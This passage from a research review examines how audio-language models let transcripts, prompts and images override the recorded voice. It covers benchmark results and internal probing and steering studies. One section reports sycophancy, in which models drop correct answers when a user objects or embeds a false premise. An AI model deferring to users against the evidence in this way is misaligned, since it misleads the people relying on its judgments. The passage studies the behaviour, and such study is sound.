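In VoxParadox, Pang and colleagues used only explicit wording. GPT-4o wrote sentences that assert the false attribute and never mention the true one, and the models' answers matched the false claims 64% of the time on average. Bartelds and colleagues used only implicit wording in their accent and age tests. None of the travel passages mentions where the speaker comes from, and neither of the child's monologues gives an age. One monologue is about preschool and crayons, and the other uses a small child's grammar ("he taked my truck"). The four realtime systems still judged the adult speakers to be children in 135 of 160 runs, or 84%.

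The 84% and 64% figures don't establish that hints mislead models more than claims do, because no system took both tests. VoxParadox covers ten tasks and lists the false answer among the options, while the realtime systems estimated age without answer options, after a prompt told them to go by the voice. The amount of misleading text also differs. A monologue in which nearly every phrase could come from a four-year-old is stronger evidence of age than one sentence in which a speaker claims to embrace being old.

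The comparison shows that a system can get a speaker's age badly wrong even when the speaker says nothing false about themselves. To find out whether claims or hints mislead more, researchers would need to test the same systems on the same voices reading both kinds of script, and ask the same question each time.

### Filters that look for emotion words

Removing every sentence that contains an emotion word from an emotion test would do little to stop models from relying on the transcript. Chen and colleagues point out that words such as "furious" and "delighted" let models do well on many existing datasets from the transcript alone. But Corrêa and colleagues' implicit sentences contain no emotion words, and three of their four models still followed the words 73% to 90% of the time. A better screen is to give each transcript to a text-only language model and discard the sentences whose emotion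 it can guess.

A company might also scan live calls for words such as "scared" or "upset" and pass any call that contains them to a person. In Bartelds and colleagues' emergency scenario, the crying caller opens with "Sorry, I didn't mean to call. It was an accident — everything's fine", which contains no such words. In another of their scenarios, a caller responds to a request for volunteers with a sarcastic "Wow, what a fantastic opportunity", which a word list would probably count as enthusiasm.

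Replacing the word list with a language model that reads the transcript doesn't solve this. Bartelds and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the written openings of their three scenarios, 20 times each. It never recognised that the crying caller was distressed or that the bank customer was frightened, and it recognised the sarcasm only 5 times. A safeguard for calls like these has to analyse the recording, because the evidence is in the sound.

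## What if supplied text or an image contradicts the recording?

A model that analyses a recording usually gets other input too. A voice agent, for example, also has its instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and often a customer record, and any of these can be out of date. In Billa's example, a caller mentions having moved to San Francisco while the account record still lists New York.

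When given a false description of a sound, most older open models nearly always answer according to the description. Some newer models resist it more often, and when the text and the recording differ only in which words someone said, the best models usually go by the recording. In many models, pictures have more influence than text or sound.

### False descriptions of sounds

Wang, Deng and colleagues built their benchmark, MCR-Bench, from 3,000 samples in three tasks: answering questions about everyday sounds, identifying vocal sounds such as coughs and sighs, and naming the emotion in lines from *Friends*. They paired each recording with a true description, a false one and an irrelevant one. GPT-4o wrote the true and false descriptions from the question and its correct answer, so the false description contradicts that answer. For example, if the question is "Are people speaking?" and the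 correct answer is yes, the false description is "There are no people speaking."

The table gives the accuracy of two of their seven models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Task | Model | No description | True | Irrelevant | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds | Qwen2-Audio | 87.5% | 100.0% | 75.5% | 1.5% |
| Everyday sounds | Audio Flamingo 2 | 68.0% | 90.4% | 57.5% | 35.3% |
| Vocal sounds | Qwen2-Audio | 85.4% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 11.8% |
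| Vocal sounds | Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.0% | 98.8% | 25.3% | 1.3% |
| Emotion | Qwen2-Audio | 41.8% | 100.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Emotion | Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.8% | 80.2% | 32.9% | 15.9% |

On everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio was almost always wrong with a false description and always right with a true one. A program that copied the description without listening would score 0% with false descriptions and 100% with true ones, so the recording made almost no difference once Qwen2-Audio had a relevant description. On vocal sounds, Gazelle, an open speech model, matched the copying program's scores exactly. Without a description, it got 18.2% right, about what guessing among six labels would give.

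Audio Flamingo 2 held up best on everyday sounds but was among the worst on vocal sounds, so its resistance doesn't carry over from one task to another.

Whether the model was wrong to follow the descriptions depends on how reliable they are compared with its own listening, since the prompt left that judgment to the model. If the descriptions were right half the time, copying them would give an accuracy of about 50%. That is better than the 41.8% Qwen2-Audio gets on emotion by listening, but much worse than its 87.5% on everyday sounds. A sensible model would therefore rely more on the description for emotion and more on the recording for everyday sounds, but Qwen2-Audio copied the description on both. Its confidence didn't indicate when a description was false, since the probability it assigned to its answers was about as high with false descriptions as with true ones.

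In *Beyond Text Following*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the three tasks on five open models, with 200 test items per task. The table shows how often each model gave the answer in the false description.

| Model | Everyday sounds | Vocal sounds | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 90.5% | 80.0% | 100.0% |
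| Qwen2.5-Omni | 70.0% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 54.0% | 49.5% | 64.5% |

Qwen3-Omni did much better than the rest, though it still followed about half of the false descriptions of sounds. When Gao and colleagues removed the description and changed nothing else, the five models' average accuracy was 85.0% on everyday sounds, 75.9% on vocal sounds and 48.9% on emotion. So on the two sound tasks, the models could usually get the answer from the recording, but gave a different one when the text contradicted it. On emotion, about half of their errors would have happened without the description.

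### A misleading prompt, with and without misleading words

At DEAF's second level, Xiong and colleagues added a misleading prompt, such as "The speaker sounds cheerful and upbeat in this recording". At the third, they combined a misleading prompt with misleading spoken words. The table includes the first level, where only the spoken words are misleading, for comparison.

| Model | Emotion: words mislead | Emotion: prompt misleads | Emotion: both | Age and gender: words mislead | Age and gender: prompt misleads | Age and gender: both |
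|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 14.6% | 19.2% | 3.4% | 66.4% | 8.2% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 8.1% | 22.2% | 3.0% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.0% | 25.9% | 0.1% | 71.1% | 47.8% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 15.9% | 0.1% | 54.7% | 52.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 37.9% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| SALMONN | 9.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 72.8% | 7.3% | 27.6% |
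| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

When both kinds of text were misleading, no model got more than 3.4% of the emotion clips right, and every model's acoustic robustness score was below 7%. That score has serious flaws, but they hardly matter here because at such low accuracy it is roughly twice the accuracy. Results were similar for background sound, where Qwen3-Omni got 7.9% of the clips right and no other model got more than 2.3%.

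GPT-4o-Audio almost always followed the prompt. It was right 93.6% of the time with a correct prompt, but when the prompt and the words both indicated the same wrong emotion, it gave that emotion 99.7% of the time and the right one 0.1% of the time. In one such case, it called a happy voice angry and cited the "intensity and sharpness" of the delivery. Testing only with accurate prompts would make the model seem excellent at recognizing emotion in a voice.

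The results with only a misleading prompt are harder to interpret because the paper describes the audio inconsistently. It specifies matched clips when describing the design, but refers to "neutral-content audio" when discussing the results. If the clips were matched, the spoken words also indicated the right answer, and Qwen3-Omni's rise from 6.0% to 25.9% on emotion may not have come from the voice at all. The rise is better evidence that the model used the voice if the sentences were neutral.

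The account of the design is the more detailed of the two. If it is correct, supplied text can override the speaker's words and tone together, since both contradicted the prompt in these clips and GPT-4o-Audio still gave the prompt's answer on 94.8% of them.

The age and gender results are also odd because accuracy rose when more of the text was misleading. Audio Flamingo 3 got 8.2% right when only the prompt was misleading and 31.9% when the spoken words were too, and SALMONN shows the same pattern. The most likely reason is that the prompts differed as well as the clips. When only the prompt was misleading, Xiong and colleagues had it state the false trait outright, as in "The female speaker is sharing her thoughts." For the conflict clips, they wrote prompts to fit what each speaker was saying, which may have made some of them less direct. The three levels therefore don't reliably represent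 increasing interference.

### Disputes over which words someone said

None of DEAF's published prompts includes a warning that the description may be false. Billa's prompts for his benchmark, ALME, include such a warning and an instruction to go by the recording. The table shows how often models still followed the altered transcript, as a share of valid answers on ALME's 57,602 items.

| Language | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
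|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.1% | 11.3% | 39.2% | 69.2% |
| Italian | 8.9% | 21.4% | 40.1% | 70.4% |
| Portuguese | 10.3% | 21.9% | 49.4% | 71.5% |
| German | 11.3% | 13.6% | 48.5% | 63.6% |
| French | 12.6% | 19.8% | 47.7% | 71.0% |
| Arabic | 19.9% | 25.1% | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| Japanese | 30.2% | 30.2% | 55.1% | 51.8% |
| Chinese | 31.8% | 42.8% | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| Eight languages combined | 16.6% | 23.2% | 48.8% | 63.2% |

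An overall rate of 16.6% means Gemini followed the recording in about five out of six conflicts, and in English it did so 92% of the time. "Text dominance" is a misleading name for this behavior, but an agent that gets one in six disputed words wrong would still be a poor choice for taking down addresses or doses.

This kind of conflict is easier for a model than those in MCR-Bench and DEAF in at least two ways. The prompt specifies which source to trust, and the evidence in the sound consists of words, which speech encoders mainly learn to capture. Newer models can still do poorly. When Gao and colleagues ran 200 of the English items, Qwen3-Omni followed the transcript 75.0% of the time, more often than it followed false descriptions of sounds. It got 99.0% right without the transcript, so it could make out the words.

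Three of Billa's four models relied on the transcript more in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese than in European languages. Mishearing explains little of this for Gemini, which answered 96.2% of the Chinese questions correctly from the recording alone, but it could explain more for GPT-4o, which got 86.0% right. The fourth model, Qwen2-Audio, showed the opposite pattern. Billa suggests its training data may be responsible, but he couldn't check this.

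The type of change matters too. Gemini followed the transcript in 29.2% of cases when it contained a "not" that the speaker never said, compared with 17.0% when it left out a "not" and 11.6% when it changed an adjective. All four models did worst on the added negations. Billa suggests this is because a word the speaker didn't say leaves no distinctive sound to contradict the text, which seems plausible.

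Qwen2-Audio's 63.2% partly reflects the order of Billa's prompts, which put the text after the audio. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Qwen2-Audio followed the text 70% to 71% of the time when the text came after the audio, but 47% to 50% of the time when the text came first. Ultravox, an open model that joins Whisper's encoder to the language model Llama 3.1, followed the text 56% to 66% of the time, with no such drop when the text came first. So Qwen2-Audio seems to favour whichever source it received last, while Ultravox has a milder but steadier preference for text.

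### Would a second text do the same?

Billa ran a control to test whether these errors are just a failure to follow instructions. He gave Gemini two transcripts, one made by Whisper and described as verified, the other altered and described as possibly containing errors. He used only the 53,747 items on which Whisper had transcribed the disputed element correctly.

Gemini followed the altered transcript in 1.6% of these conflicts between two texts, about a tenth of its rate when the other source was a recording. The rate was 1.0% when Billa used the original transcript instead of Whisper's. The gap was even wider for GPT-4o, which followed the altered transcript 0.9% of the time with two texts and 23.2% of the time with a recording. Both models can evidently follow an instruction about which source to trust when both sources are written.

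The tenfold gap is probably too large, however, because the instructions weren't equally strong. With two transcripts, the prompt described one as reliable and instructed the model to trust it if they disagreed. With a recording, the prompt said that the transcript might be wrong but not that the audio was reliable. The stronger wording lowers the error rate with two transcripts, which makes the gap look wider. Billa acknowledges that this wording is arguably stronger but wrongly concludes that it makes the comparison conservative.

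The prompt's wording has a large effect on this task. In a separate experiment on English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the transcript 19% of the time with the usual warning and 3.8% of the time when the prompt called the transcript deliberately corrupted. For English alone, the stronger warning lowered the rate to 2.0%, close to the rate with two texts. A fair comparison would use equally strong wording in both versions and would probably find a smaller gap.

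Billa also considered whether the recordings were a worse source than text. Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone and 93.9% from Whisper's transcript, so he concludes that audio preserves more information than the transcript does. That holds for Whisper's transcripts but not for transcripts in general, since Gemini got 98.2% right from the correct ones. Most of the recordings' advantage over Whisper's transcripts comes from a few languages, with gaps of 12.7 points in Arabic and 8.0 in Japanese but no more than 1 point in any European language.

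GPT-4o, by contrast, is less accurate from the recording (92.7%) than from Whisper's transcript (96.2%). Errors in recognizing speech could therefore explain a little of its reliance on the supplied transcript.

Billa fine-tuned Ultravox to find out which part of a model is responsible, then tested it on types of change it hadn't trained on. Training only the projector raised the rate of following the transcript from about 49% to 76%. Training the language model with LoRA, a method that adds small sets of trainable weights to a frozen model, lowered the rate to about 25%.

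Billa concludes that the preference for text lies in the language model rather than in the audio encoder. The LoRA result does show that the encoder supplies enough information for a retrained language model to do much better, but the improvement depended heavily on the language. In English the rate fell from 37.4% to 7.6%, whereas in Arabic it fell only from 57.3% to 54.2%, and in Japanese from 52.8% to 48.5%. For Arabic and Japanese, the experiment leaves open whether the encoder, the projector or the training was at fault.

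### Deferring to the user, or distrusting the sound?

Language models tend to agree with users even when the evidence contradicts them, a tendency called *sycophancy*. A model that accepts a false description of a recording might be doing this, in which case its errors would be weak evidence of how it treats sound.

Deference to the user can't easily explain the errors in ALME. The user there asks for an answer based on the recording, so a deferential model would ignore the transcript. Deference explains the errors in DEAF much better, because the prompt there contains a claim about the voice followed by a question about it. Some models may answer as if the claim were settled.

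In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) measured deference in audio models with 4,319 questions. In most of their tests, a model answers once and then the user expresses doubt, rejects the answer or proposes a different one. Their *misleading susceptibility score* is the share of correct first answers that change:

$$\mathrm{MSS} = \frac{\text{correct first answers that then changed}}{\text{all correct first answers}}$$

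Arithmetic problems and moral questions, which can be written or spoken without losing anything, were tested with every combination of written and spoken questions and replies.

| Model | Both written | Written question, spoken reply | Spoken question, written reply | Both spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.8% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 20.5% |
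| GPT-4o-mini family | 3.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Average | 14.1% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 41.5% |

The models gave up some correct answers even when everything was in writing, so part of the problem has nothing to do with sound. When the questions were spoken, spoken objections changed more than twice as many answers as written ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the models simply gave less weight to sound.

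The jump in the last column might not be deference either. If the models deferred more to spoken users, they should also accept more of their valid corrections, but the share of wrong first answers that the models corrected rose only from 19.1% to 22.7% when the reply was spoken instead of written. Yao and colleagues think the jump may reflect confident agreement with the user rather than random instability. But the score counts any change of answer, whether or not the new answer agrees with the user, and a second piece of audio may have confused some models.

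In another of their tests, which is closer to DEAF, the user's request includes a wrong answer, as in "Analyze the provided audio about [wrong answer]." On MMAU, a set of questions about environmental sounds, speech and music, this changed between 46% and 66% of correct answers, depending on the model. On spoken arithmetic, it changed 2.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers, 1.6% of GPT-4o-mini's and 3.5% of Qwen2.5-Omni's.

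If those three models were only deferring to the user, they should have changed their arithmetic answers too. They may keep answers they can work out again and change those that depend on the audio. However, the request also makes more sense for sounds, since a clip can be "about" a violin but hardly about the number 42. Openly proposing the wrong answer was less effective on MMAU, changing only 8.8% of Gemini's correct answers, possibly because the model then had access to its first answer, which it didn't when the false premise came with the question.

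Models seem to accept false text both because they defer to the user and because they rely too little on the sound, and how much each contributes probably varies from test to test. Researchers could separate the two by attributing the same false claim to the user in some trials and to an automatic log in others.

### When there is a picture as well

Omni models can also receive images. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, gave ten of them a sentence, a picture and a sound that had nothing to do with each other, such as a sentence about a bird, a picture of a car and the sound of a piano. The models had to choose which of three options best described what the example was "mainly about". Each option matched one of the inputs. The *modality selection rate* for an input type $m$ is

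$$\mathrm{MSR}(m) = \frac{N_m}{N}$$

where $N_m$ is the number of items on which the model chose the option matching $m$ and $N$ is the total, which was 1,000. A model with no preference would score about 33% for each type.

Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it on 82% of items, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it on 72% and the text on only 7%. The other two, the open models Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the text on 52%. No model chose the sound on more than 21% of items, and most chose it on 10% or fewer. Ming-Lite-Omni chose it on 1%.

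When Yan and colleagues tested the inputs two at a time, all ten models favored pictures over both text and sound, and text over sound. Yet Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni had preferred text when all three inputs were present. Adding a sound that Ming-Lite-Omni almost never chose reversed its preference between pictures and text. A model's preference can evidently change with the inputs present, so a test with two inputs may not predict what happens with three.

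The question has no right answer, so none of these choices is a mistake. A person might also say that an example is mainly about the picture. The test doesn't cover voices, because its sounds came from sources such as animals, vehicles and instruments.

Other studies have asked questions that have a right answer. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) tested models on videos in which an object is visible but makes no sound, and most models failed to detect the silence. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni reported sounds that it had inferred only from the picture. When asked to describe the audio, it began describing a man and a table.

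*C³PO* (2026), a benchmark that combines video, images, audio and text, reports that models often let text or sound override visual input. The results suggest that the task affects which input a model follows, but they call for caution because Gemini generated the test items and Qwen3-Omni graded the answers.

Models therefore don't always follow text over other inputs. In every one of Yan and colleagues' two-way tests between text and pictures, the models favored the pictures. All ten models also favored both text and pictures over sound, but Billa's results show that models can favor sound over text when the sound consists of words and the prompt tells the model to go by them.

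## Does the model fail to hear the voice, or hear it and ignore it?

When a model calls a weeping voice cheerful, its answer doesn't show where the error happened. The sound of crying may never have reached the language model, or it may have reached it without affecting the answer. A better encoder would help in the first case but not in the second.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, sort the possible errors into three kinds:

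- *Perception failure.* The encoder or projector loses the cue, so the language model never receives it.
- *Interpretation failure.* The cue arrives, but the language model represents it as the wrong thing, such as a frightened voice as an angry one.
- *Underuse.* The language model represents the cue correctly, but its answer doesn't reflect it.

The answer depends on the cue and the model. Information about emotion, speaking style and gender usually reaches the language model, which then makes too little use of it. The encoder loses some information about lower-level properties, such as which of three versions of a sentence is loudest. All of this evidence comes from open models, because collecting it requires access to a model's internal activations.

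### What gets through the encoder

The basic tool is the *linear probe*. Researchers play labelled clips to a model, record its activations at one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from those activations. The model itself doesn't change. If the classifier does well on new clips, the information is present at that layer.

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify speaking style. Their recordings contain the same sentences in seven styles, including whispered, laughing and sad, so the words don't indicate the style. They tested each probe on a speaker left out of its training data. In the later encoder layers of all four models they studied, the probes were right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Probe accuracy rose from about 50% at the first layer to over 80% at the last even in Whisper, one of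 the four, which was trained only to transcribe. The projectors lost little of this information.

Peng and Nuchged used probes to test for emotion and for intonation that turns a statement into a question. They also ran each encoder with random weights, because even an untrained network passes on some properties of the sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5, which all have Whisper-style encoders, probes on the projector's output identified emotion with 69% to 92% accuracy, 28 to 35 points higher than with the untrained encoders.

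The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, which has a different kind of encoder. On CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotional speech, probe accuracy peaked at about 84% halfway through the encoder and then fell before the sound reached the language model. On VESUS, another emotion dataset, it never got above 52%. Peng and Nuchged count this as the only real perception failure among their models. The emotional information may have been weakened rather than lost, at least on CREMA-D, which they also used to test the language model. A simple classifier could still recover 0.93 of a possible 2 bits about the emotion from a late layer of Phi-4's language model.

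Pang and colleagues probed Audio Flamingo 3 on VoxParadox and found that it both loses information about the voice and underuses what it keeps. For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, the probes were most accurate in the early or middle encoder layers and less accurate at the last layer, which feeds the projector. Many also lost accuracy at the projector. But on every task the probes were much more accurate than the model's own answers, a difference the paper calls a *utilization gap*. For recognising a repeated speaker, probe accuracy kept rising deeper inside the language model, although the model answered only 23.5% of those questions correctly.

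VoxParadox's false claims can give away the true answers, which makes it less than ideal for training probes. A speaker who claims to be female always has a male voice, so a probe can get gender right from the words alone by reversing the claim. The same may be true of emotion, since the benchmark pairs happy with sad and angry with neutral. Pang and colleagues also repeated the analysis on tasks built from VoxCeleb2, a collection of real speakers with no planted claims, and found the same two patterns.

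They also probed CLAP, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions rather than to transcribe speech. It kept acoustic information through its last layer. They suggest this could explain why Audio Flamingo 2, whose encoder is based on CLAP, scored highest on VoxParadox. That explanation is doubtful, because the model's lead came entirely from the gender questions.

Pang and colleagues gave Audio Flamingo 3 the output of two earlier encoder layers as well as the last. Accuracy rose only from 17.4% to 19.8%, or to 20.8% when they amplified one of the added layers. But the language model had not been trained to use these extra signals, so the small gain doesn't show that the loss in the encoder is unimportant.

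### What the language model makes of it

A probe can find information that the language model cannot use. The *logit lens* is a more demanding test because it relies on the model's own vocabulary. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's state into scores for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would tend to answer if it stopped there.

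Peng and Nuchged used it to check whether the scores for words such as "question" and "statement" matched the intonation. They measured how often the scores favoured "question" more strongly for a randomly chosen question than for a randomly chosen statement. Chance is 0.5, and they treated 0.75 or more as good evidence that the model represents the difference.

To measure how much of this reached the answers, they tested each model in three conditions: the transcript alone, the recording, and the transcript with a written note that states the cue. The scores are the share of clips of each kind that the model recognised. From these they calculated

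$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{recording} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with note} - \text{transcript}}$$

Suppose a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript alone, 90% from the transcript with the written note, and 41% from the recording. The recording then gives $(41-20)/(90-20) = 30\%$ of the improvement that the note gives. The results below cover 11 combinations of model and dataset. Peng and Nuchged left out a twelfth because DeSTA2.5's training data included CREMA-D.

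| Model | Question or statement | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underuse | 48%, underuse | 24%, partly misread |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, underuse | 23%, perception failure | 16%, perception failure |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underuse | 92%, mostly used | 43%, underuse |
| DeSTA2.5 | 0%, underuse | Left out | 59%, underuse |

The lens showed a clear representation of the cue in eight of the 11, but in seven of those eight the answers reflected only part of it.

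The evidence for those seven isn't equally strong. Four of them concern intonation, where the lens ranked questions above statements fairly well, but a trained classifier recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 of a possible 1 bit for three of the models. For Audio Flamingo 3, the margin of error includes zero. By contrast, the classifier separated DeSTA2.5's internal states perfectly, yet the model answered "statement" to every clip. Some of the paired sentences differ slightly in wording, so the classifier may have used wording as well as intonation.

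Underuse of the voice is clearest for Audio Flamingo 3 on VESUS. A late layer carried 1.55 of a possible 2 bits of information about the emotion, but the model recognised only 57% of the clips, averaged over the four emotions. The written note is a tough standard for comparison, because it leaves nothing to interpret, while an acted voice can be unclear. But unclear voices can't explain this gap, because the layer already carried clearer information about the emotion than the model's answers did.

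The lens scores also show what underuse can look like. They measure whether the model leans further towards "angry" for angry clips than for others, not whether it leans far enough to answer "angry". A model strongly biased towards answering "neutral" can rank every clip correctly and still give the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues' sarcasm test likewise found shifts in Qwen3-Omni's leaning that never changed an answer.

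### Changing the internal state

If the representation affects the answer, changing it should change the answer. Peng and Nuchged tested this in two ways, at whichever layer the lens had worked best.

First, they averaged the model's states for clips of one kind, such as angry ones, and subtracted the average for the other kind, such as neutral ones. They then added a multiple of this difference to the state from which the model produces its answer:

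$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d, \qquad d = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $h$ is the state, $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the two averages and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In all 18 combinations of model and two-way contrast, a larger $\alpha$ made the corresponding answer more likely.

The second method, *activation patching*, uses states that occur naturally. The researchers ran the model on one clip, copied its state at a single layer and position, and pasted it into a run on a different clip. On VESUS, all 16 swaps moved the answer towards the emotion of the first clip. The shifts were large in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5 but small in Phi-4, whose encoder had passed on less information.

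The first method applies the same push to every clip, angry or not. With $\alpha$ at 2, it raised Qwen2.5-Omni's recognition of angry clips in CREMA-D from 36.6% to 100%, but a model that always answered "angry" would also score 100%. At high strengths, some clips of the opposite kind did switch. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the push moves all the answers in one direction and doesn't selectively correct the wrong ones. A real repair would raise the score on angry clips without affecting neutral ones.

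The choice of layer weakens the result further in some cases. DeSTA2.5's best layer on VESUS was its last, where the lens reads nearly the same scores that decide the answer. Changing the state there is bound to change the answer, whether or not the model normally uses the voice.

They also broke the states down into a large dictionary of simpler features and found that 33 to 102 of them accounted for most of the effect. Pushing only those features had a similar result in 17 of the 18 combinations. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, some of the emotion features rose and fell with the loudness of the voice (correlations of 0.51 to 0.73 on CREMA-D), which suggests that they respond to sound.

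### What happens when text contradicts the recording

Peng and Nuchged found that models can underuse the voice even in clips where nothing contradicts it. Two other teams traced what happens inside a model when it is given text that differs from the recording.

*Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that DeSTA models combine audio and text gradually across layers, while Qwen models combine them mostly near the last layer.

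*Who Wins the Conflict?* looks for *circuits*, the small sets of components that a model relies on for a task. To find them, the researchers scored each component $v$ by how much it contributed to the choice between two answers:

$$S(v) = \left(a_v^{\text{clean}} - a_v^{\text{cf}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{a_v} F(\tilde{e}_k)$$

The first factor is how much the component's activation changes when a fact in the input changes, for example from "closed" to "open". The second is how sensitive the answer score $F$ is to that component, averaged over $K$ inputs $\tilde{e}_k$ that run from one version of the input to the other. The top 20% of components in Qwen2-Audio, and the top 10% in Ultravox, were enough to reproduce most of each model's behaviour.

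In Qwen2-Audio, the circuits that first process text and audio barely overlap, but they share many components closer to the answer. The internal representations of speech and text also become more alike in the later layers of both models.

The researchers then disabled the text circuit by replacing its activations with averages. When the text and the recording disagreed about an adjective, Qwen2-Audio now followed the recording 82% of the time, up from 33%, and Ultravox 92%, up from 37%. They conclude that text actively suppresses intact audio information. The results show that the audio information is intact, but suppression is harder to establish. With only two possible answers, removing the evidence for one will favour the other, whether the text had been blocking the audio or outweighing it. The disagreements were also about which words someone said, so they didn't involve tone.

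In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) used prompts with written claims that contradicted the gender or emotion conveyed by a speaker's voice. They first checked that each model could do the task from the audio alone, since otherwise the text would have nothing to override. They then examined the internals of Qwen2-Audio, the most text-dominant of the models that passed.

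A probe identified the speaker's gender perfectly from the 13th encoder layer onwards, and the projector preserved that information. But when Banerjee and colleagues used a method similar to the one above to estimate how much each part of the input affected the answer, text scored about 18 times as high as audio (3.29 against 0.18). The influence of the audio peaked at layer 9 of the language model and had almost vanished by the last layers. Making the audio signal up to five times stronger didn't help, and at the highest setting the model could hardly do the task.

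The ratio applies to prompts that state a wrong answer outright, where one would expect text to count for a lot, so it doesn't mean Qwen2-Audio gives sound one eighteenth of the weight in general. Gender is one of the easiest things to hear in a voice, so a probe that detects it perfectly doesn't imply that emotion or sarcasm comes through as clearly.

Banerjee and colleagues' most informative experiment traced how the claim reaches the answer. In a language model, each position in the sequence can draw on earlier ones through attention. They first blocked the answer position from drawing on the claim, and the model still followed the text 98% of the time. They then blocked every position after the claim from drawing on it, including the question and the answer options. The share of answers that matched the voice rose from 0% to 53% for emotion and from 7% to 72% for gender. The model had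 evidently copied the claim into the positions between the claim and the answer, and read it from there.

Some of that change may come from damage to the model, because the wider block also lowered its accuracy on items it had previously got right, to 37% for emotion and 80% for gender. A narrower block on the middle layers, tested on freely written answers, reduced the claim's influence without lowering accuracy in this way, while a block on the late layers had no effect. So the middle layers seem to matter most in this type of conflict, even though text and speech become most alike in later layers. Only one model has been analysed this way, so the route could differ in others.

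### How much do the answers depend on the words?

Koduru and colleagues compared what their probes could read with how the models described each speaker's tone. They call their measure the *leakage ratio*:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, e)}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the tone the model names, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the speaking style. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. A ratio near 100% means the answers vary with the sentence, and one near 0% means they vary with the style. Chroma, in the table below, is an open model that replies in a cloned voice.

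| | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, best encoder layer | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Probe accuracy, last layer | 79% | 60% | 74% |
| Answers that match the style | 19.7% | 22.6% | 53.7% |
| Leakage ratio, individual sentences | 97.7% | 84.4% | 27.2% |
| Leakage ratio, sentences in seven groups | 78.7% | 31.8% | 2.0% |

The 97.7% compares two measures of association, so it isn't the share of answers that Qwen2-Audio based on the words. The comparison favours the sentences because there are many more of them than styles. Even random answers would produce a high ratio, because with only a few clips per sentence, some answers will be associated with particular sentences by chance. To make the comparison fairer, Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven groups by vocabulary. All three ratios fell, but their order stayed the same.

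Other results confirm that Qwen2-Audio mostly follows the words. It gave the same answer for all seven styles on 30.5% of the sentences, compared with 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. It described "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. It described a weather forecast as "neutral" in every style, while Qwen2.5-Omni described the whispered version as whispering and the sad one as sleepy.

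In the last two rows, Qwen2.5-Omni is very responsive to the voice. This seems hard to reconcile with its heavy dependence on the words in VoxParadox, where it got only 7.95% of the answers right and its answers matched the speaker's false claim 75.2% of the time.

Part of the answer is that the leakage ratio measures sensitivity, and a model can be sensitive to a voice without describing it correctly. For example, calling sad speech "sleepy" lowers the ratio but still counts as an error. Qwen2.5-Omni described nearly half of the clips incorrectly even in the test where it seemed to do well.

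Two of the seven styles were also unusually easy to recognise. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94% of the whispers and 85% of the laughter, but averaged about 39% on the other five styles, including 30% on the sad clips. VoxParadox contains no whispering or laughter, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3% on its emotion questions.

Every VoxParadox speaker states the wrong answer aloud, and the answer options repeat it. Koduru and colleagues found that explicit wording overrides tone in their recordings too. Only sentences with explicit emotion words, such as "I am really, really happy", got the same answer from every model in every style. So Qwen2.5-Omni can react strongly to a striking delivery when the words don't settle the answer, and still follow the words when they name one.

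### Why the words win

Researchers have proposed three main causes: the encoders are trained to transcribe speech, the language models are trained on text, and the models rarely need to attend to the voice to do well on their training data.

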